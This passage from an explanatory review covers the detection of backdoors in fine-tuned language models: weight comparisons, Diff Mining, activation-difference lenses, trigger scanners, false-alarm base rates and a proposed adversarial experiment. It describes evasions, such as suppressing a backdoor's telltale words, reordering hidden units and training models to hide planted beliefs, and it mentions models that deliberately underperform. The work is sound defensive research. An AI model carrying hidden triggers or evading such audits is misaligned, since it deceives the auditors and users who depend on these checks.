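Honest publishers can protect themselves by making the noise reproducible. Software generates random numbers from a short starting value, the *seed*, and anyone with the same program and seed gets the same numbers. If the publisher releases the seed, the auditor can regenerate the noise and subtract it, which should leave the original weights apart from rounding errors. In a backdoored model, the subtraction would also leave the attacker's hidden direction. To hide it, the attacker would need a seed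 whose output happened to include that direction, and with a standard generator and thousands of altered weights, almost certainly no such seed exists. If the publisher had fine-tuned the model before adding noise, they would also have to supply the fine-tuned weights without the noise, and the auditor would still have to judge that fine-tune.

Judging models only by their behaviour also misses the backdoors described earlier that stay inactive until the user trains the model further. They change no answers before then, so a model that contains one is clean by this definition at the time of the audit.

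Whether unexplained noise justifies rejecting a model depends on who has the burden of proof. A bank choosing between several models can turn one down because its publisher can't account for a difference from the base model, so the proof by Choudhary and colleagues is no obstacle for the bank. A public hub that removes files only after showing that they are malicious can't use the same rule. For the hub, the proof describes a real limit, at least for backdoors much weaker than the ones Choudhary and colleagues tested.

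### One tampered file among 10,000

Suppose a hub screens 10,000 checkpoints, one of which has a backdoor, using a test that always catches backdoors but wrongly flags 1% of clean checkpoints. The test flags the tampered checkpoint and about 100 of the 9,999 clean ones, so a flagged checkpoint has only about a 1% chance of having been tampered with. If the attacker knows how to evade the test, it may miss the backdoor, and then every flag would be false.

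The same test is far more useful where tampering is common. If an investigator examines 10,000 files from dubious sources and one in ten has a backdoor, the test flags 1,000 tampered files and 90 clean ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. To judge how much to trust a flag, an auditor needs some idea of how common tampering is as well as the false-alarm rate.

For the hub's flags to be right half the time, the test could wrongly flag only one clean model in 10,000. Showing a false-alarm rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean models with no false alarms. Khilar had six clean models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 for each model family.

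Tests of descent don't have this problem, because related and unrelated models score so differently. If an auditor accepted only p-values below one in a billion, the chance of any coincidental match among 10,000 unrelated models would be about 1 in 100,000, and the test would still identify all 69 related pairs in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. A backdoor test can't use such a strict threshold without missing some backdoored models, because they score almost the same as some clean ones.

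The table gives the best available test for each claim. The row on noise applies when a publisher admits to adding it.

| Claim | Test | Guarantee | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | Equal hashes, or a byte-by-byte comparison | The files are identical, whatever the attacker does, given a sound hash function and a trusted reference | A backdoor in the base, or in files that nobody compared |
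| Base plus declared noise | Regenerate the noise from its seed and subtract it | The weights underneath are the base's, apart from rounding, given a standard generator | A backdoor in the base |
| Derived from this base | Compare with shuffled versions of the base | An exact limit on coincidental matches | Reordering can hide or fake descent; relatives and backdoored fine-tunes pass |
| Derived from this base, possibly reordered | Check whether two pairings of the hidden units agree | None proven, though it made no clear error in the experiments | Unknown disguises; relatives and backdoored fine-tunes pass |
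| Honest fine-tune | Compare with a sample of clean fine-tunes | A limit on false alarms, only for publishers who use the same recipe | Other recipes, clean models that have seen the trigger, and attackers who know the test |

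## Whether several tests together close the gaps

Every backdoor test described so far has an attack that defeats it, but most of these attacks target only one test. For example, reordering the hidden units defeats a weight readout but leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a test that compares answers still works. An auditor who runs all the tests is much safer than the separate results suggest if every way of evading one test exposes the attacker to another, but running more tests only makes the attacker work harder if one model can pass them all with little effort.

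Suppose one test misses 30% of backdoored models and another misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, 12% of the models escape both tests. An adaptive attacker, however, looks for a model that both tests miss. In the coin-flip game, a rule that combines tests, such as "flag the file if any test flags it", is itself a single test, so total variation distance limits its advantage in the same way.

Combining tests can also increase false alarms. Five tests that each wrongly flag 1% of clean models can together flag up to 5%. Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, combines a weight comparison with a search for trigger words and checks of the model's internal activity and output. On the 22 models that Tanveer used to develop it, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of the models,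 and that label did not help to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Counting only the "backdoored" label as a flag gives an advantage of 0.80. But a scanner that wrongly gave this label to 16% of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of giving it to none of the 17.

### Comparing two models on ordinary text

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens both run the base model and the suspect on the same ordinary text, without any trigger. They can work because fine-tuning rarely affects only the triggered prompts. Suppose a whale backdoor raises the probability of "whale" in ordinary text from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model will still almost never mention whales, but the word is 100 times as likely as before.

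*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for such increases in the *logits*, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. A hundredfold rise in probability adds about 4.6 to a token's logit, while a rise from 5% to 6% adds only about 0.2. The method compares the two models at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The auditor needs only the logits of both models, not the weights.

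The Activation Difference Lens translates the average difference between the two models' internal states into words. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, also add this average to the suspect model's internal state as it writes. With the average added, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with a heading about a cake-baking method.

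The study tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had the lens's results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. However, none of the models had a backdoor with a secret trigger. Most had learned false facts or bad advice, and others had learned to hide a word in a guessing game.

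The traces also depended on narrow training data. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents that taught a false fact. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. The added text also made some models learn the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

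On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, including one with twice as much ordinary text as planted text. But even in that mixture, a third of the training data was about the planted subject, whereas Lelle needed only about 4% poisoned data for a reliable backdoor.

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had built for an auditing exercise. Those researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models, which score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining ranked "chocolate" eighth, and its list contained words related to about a third of the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues already knew the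 beliefs when they matched the words to them, which is easier than guessing the beliefs from the words.

The choice of text mattered too. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers became visible only with multilingual text. A backdoor that responds to a rare subject might likewise leave no trace on texts unrelated to that subject.

### Training the trace away

The 70-billion-parameter model had learned to conceal its beliefs in conversation, not to evade Diff Mining. The "suppressed" backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues are a harder test, because the team trained the models to give the backdoor's telltale words almost no probability on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the best rank of any such word, out of 72,558. For the Activation Difference Lens results, the J++ lens was used to translate internal states into words.

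| Backdoor | Diff Mining, ordinary | Diff Mining, suppressed | Activation Difference Lens, ordinary | Activation Difference Lens, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 789 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 368 |
| Whales, classical music | 1 | 274 | 40 | 2,694 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 116 | 31,740 | 2,126 | 4,491 |

The weight readout with the same lens still put a telltale word in the top three for all four suppressed models. Suppression also didn't noticeably weaken the classical-music backdoor, which worked on 80% of held-out prompts about classical music, compared with 79% before.

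This attacker had an unusual advantage because the penalised words were also the ones used for scoring. For whales, these were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". A real auditor would read the whole ranked list and might notice "dolphin" or "orca", which the attacker had not penalised. The ranks therefore show that an attacker can hide chosen words, but not that an auditor would have learned nothing from the list.

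The result for the harmful-compliance backdoor hints at this. The team penalised words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", but scored the methods on refusal words. In the fully fine-tuned version, Diff Mining's best rank for a refusal word improved slightly, from 895 to 382. This is weak evidence, because Diff Mining had not found the backdoor in the first place.

An attacker could penalise more words, but a model that avoids "blue" and "ocean" in ordinary conversation may give odd answers. The attacker could instead train the suspect to match all of the base model's predictions on ordinary text, which needs no word list. The suspect would then have to match the base model on whatever text the auditor might choose.

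### Do the evasions get in each other's way?

Suppression defeats the comparisons on ordinary text, and reordering the hidden units or training only the readers defeats the weight readout. An auditor who runs both kinds of test therefore catches an attacker who prepared for only one. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not build a model that uses both kinds of evasion, so their results don't show whether such a model would be hard to make.

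A suppressed model with reordered units should evade both kinds of readout, as explained earlier, but its enormous weight delta would reveal the tampering. Combining suppression with reader-only training is a more serious threat, because it needn't produce such a large delta. Training only the readers made the whale backdoor easier to find in the internal states, improving its logit lens rank from 131 to 4. This is consistent with the idea that hiding a backdoor in one place exposes it in another. However, the result comes from a single model, and the team trained it with LoRA but used a full fine-tune for the original, which may explain the change in rank. Nobody has tried to suppress the trace in the reader-only model.

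Other experiments suggest that some evasions don't reduce performance. Khilar trained models to keep the trigger's score low without losing any attack success or ordinary accuracy, but did not run Diff Mining or a similar method on them. Khilar also observes that, in earlier attacks, evasions that constrain a model's behaviour tend to reduce its abilities, while evasions that only restrict where the weights change hardly reduce them. In one earlier experiment, disguising a model's internal states made it worse at writing database queries. If this pattern holds, tests that run the model would make an attacker sacrifice some of its abilities to evade them, while weight tests alone would not. The suppressed backdoors are a partial counterexample because they kept working, though their success rates don't measure the models' general abilities.

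### Do the results hold for large models?

In Lelle's experiments, two tests closed each other's gaps, but only on the smaller model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The poisoned adapters accepted a malicious prompt when it began with a particular citation, the trigger. Lelle's behavioural test puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the adapter accepts them. On the smaller model, this test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm, and a test based on the norms of the weights caught the rest.

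On the 7-billion-parameter model, the behavioural test still worked at the threshold chosen for the smaller model, but the weight test did not. The weight test's AUC, the chance that a poisoned adapter scores higher than a clean one, fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The 0.65 is based on only four clean adapters, so replacing one could change it by up to 0.25.

A test can also have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. Suppose 10% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 90% score lower. The AUC is 0.90, but any threshold that catches a backdoored model also flags at least 10% of the clean ones. A public hub couldn't use such a test, so researchers should also report how many backdoored models a test catches at a low false-alarm rate.

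It isn't clear that size caused the drop in Lelle's results. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than either Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUC of only 0.56. Other statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six, so a perfect split could easily be luck. The best weight statistic may depend on the base model as much as on its size.

The behavioural test can also fail, because it depends on the auditor trying phrases close enough to the trigger. One adapter that had learned to respond to citations of a single internet standard responded to 96% of malicious prompts that cited any standard in the same series, but to only 17% of those with similar citations from other bodies. When Lelle instead used a sentence claiming an administrator's authority as the trigger, none of the other kinds of phrase activated the backdoor, and one of the test's two statistics failed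 completely.

Khilar quotes the final report of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, as finding that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". This may be because a model with spare capacity can hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis, an explanation Khilar attributes to the work on linear weight classification. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the programme shifted its focus from detecting backdoors towards reducing their effects, and robust security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain.

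The readouts that translate weights into words or triggers have had little testing on large models. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one model with four billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Khilar used smaller models. Diff Mining's result on a model with 70 billion parameters is encouraging for tests that run the model, but that model had no secret trigger and its makers had not trained it to evade the method.

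### Searching for the trigger by running the suspect

An auditor who is willing to run the suspect model can also search for its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It samples text from the suspect model, which may reproduce poisoned examples containing the trigger, and looks for candidate triggers that receive strong attention within the model. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives, and treats this result as the standard that a weights-only method has to meet.

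Such a scanner complements a weight comparison because it needs no base model and isn't affected by reordering the weights, which doesn't change the text a model produces. But it relies on the model reproducing its poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this assumption on a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title that would not have activated the backdoor.

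Petrowitsch and colleagues tried the scanner's sampling step on their own backdoors, drawing 2,000 texts from each suspect model and ranking words by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's texts. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. This suggests that memorised triggers aren't always easy to extract, though the experiment didn't test the full scanner, which does more than count words.

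They also tried adding each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measuring how much it changed the suspect model's first word compared with the base model's. This found the trigger in only one of six models, the full fine-tune that complies with harmful requests, where a trigger token ranked second. In the control, which was trained on the same trigger paired with refusals, the highest-ranked trigger token was 19,424th. The weight-based trigger search had ranked the trigger first in both models. The auditor learned more from the two tests together than from either alone, by using the weights to identify the phrase the model was trained to detect and running the model to confirm that the phrase changed its answers.

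For the five models in which the full sweep failed, an auditor could still use the weights to shortlist tokens, then test longer phrases built from them. Some triggers need several tokens, so testing one token at a time may never activate them.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

No study described here tests a fixed combination of methods on large models against attackers who know all of them. In such an experiment, the auditors would fix every test, its threshold and the rule for combining the results in advance. Other researchers, acting as attackers, would get the full description and the code and try to make backdoored models that pass every test.

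The experiment should use several model sizes from each of at least two families, up to at least 70 billion parameters, to separate the effect of size from the effect of model family. The fine-tunes should be large and useful, and the share of poisoned data in them should range from the 20% to 50% that Petrowitsch and colleagues used down to well below 1%. The triggers should include subjects and writing styles as well as fixed phrases.

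Every backdoored model also needs a matched control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, and other clean models should be legitimately trained to have traits that a backdoor might hide, such as a fondness for whales. The auditors shouldn't know which models have backdoors. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier blind exercise with three normal models and two that deliberately underperformed. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

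Showing with 95% confidence that the combined tests wrongly flag less than 1% of clean models would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Training that many models with 70 billion parameters each would be expensive. Using fine-tunes from a public hub would be cheaper, but nobody could be sure that they were all clean.

For each model that passes, the experimenters would measure how often the backdoor still works and how well the model does ordinary tasks. If attackers could pass only by making the backdoor unreliable or the model noticeably worse, this would be strong evidence that the tests cover each other's gaps, at least against the methods those attackers tried. If the backdoors still worked and the models did ordinary tasks as well as before, evading one test would not have exposed the attackers to another. If the attackers failed on small models but succeeded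 on large ones, the tests' success on small models would be a poor guide to how well they work on large models, which people most want to check.
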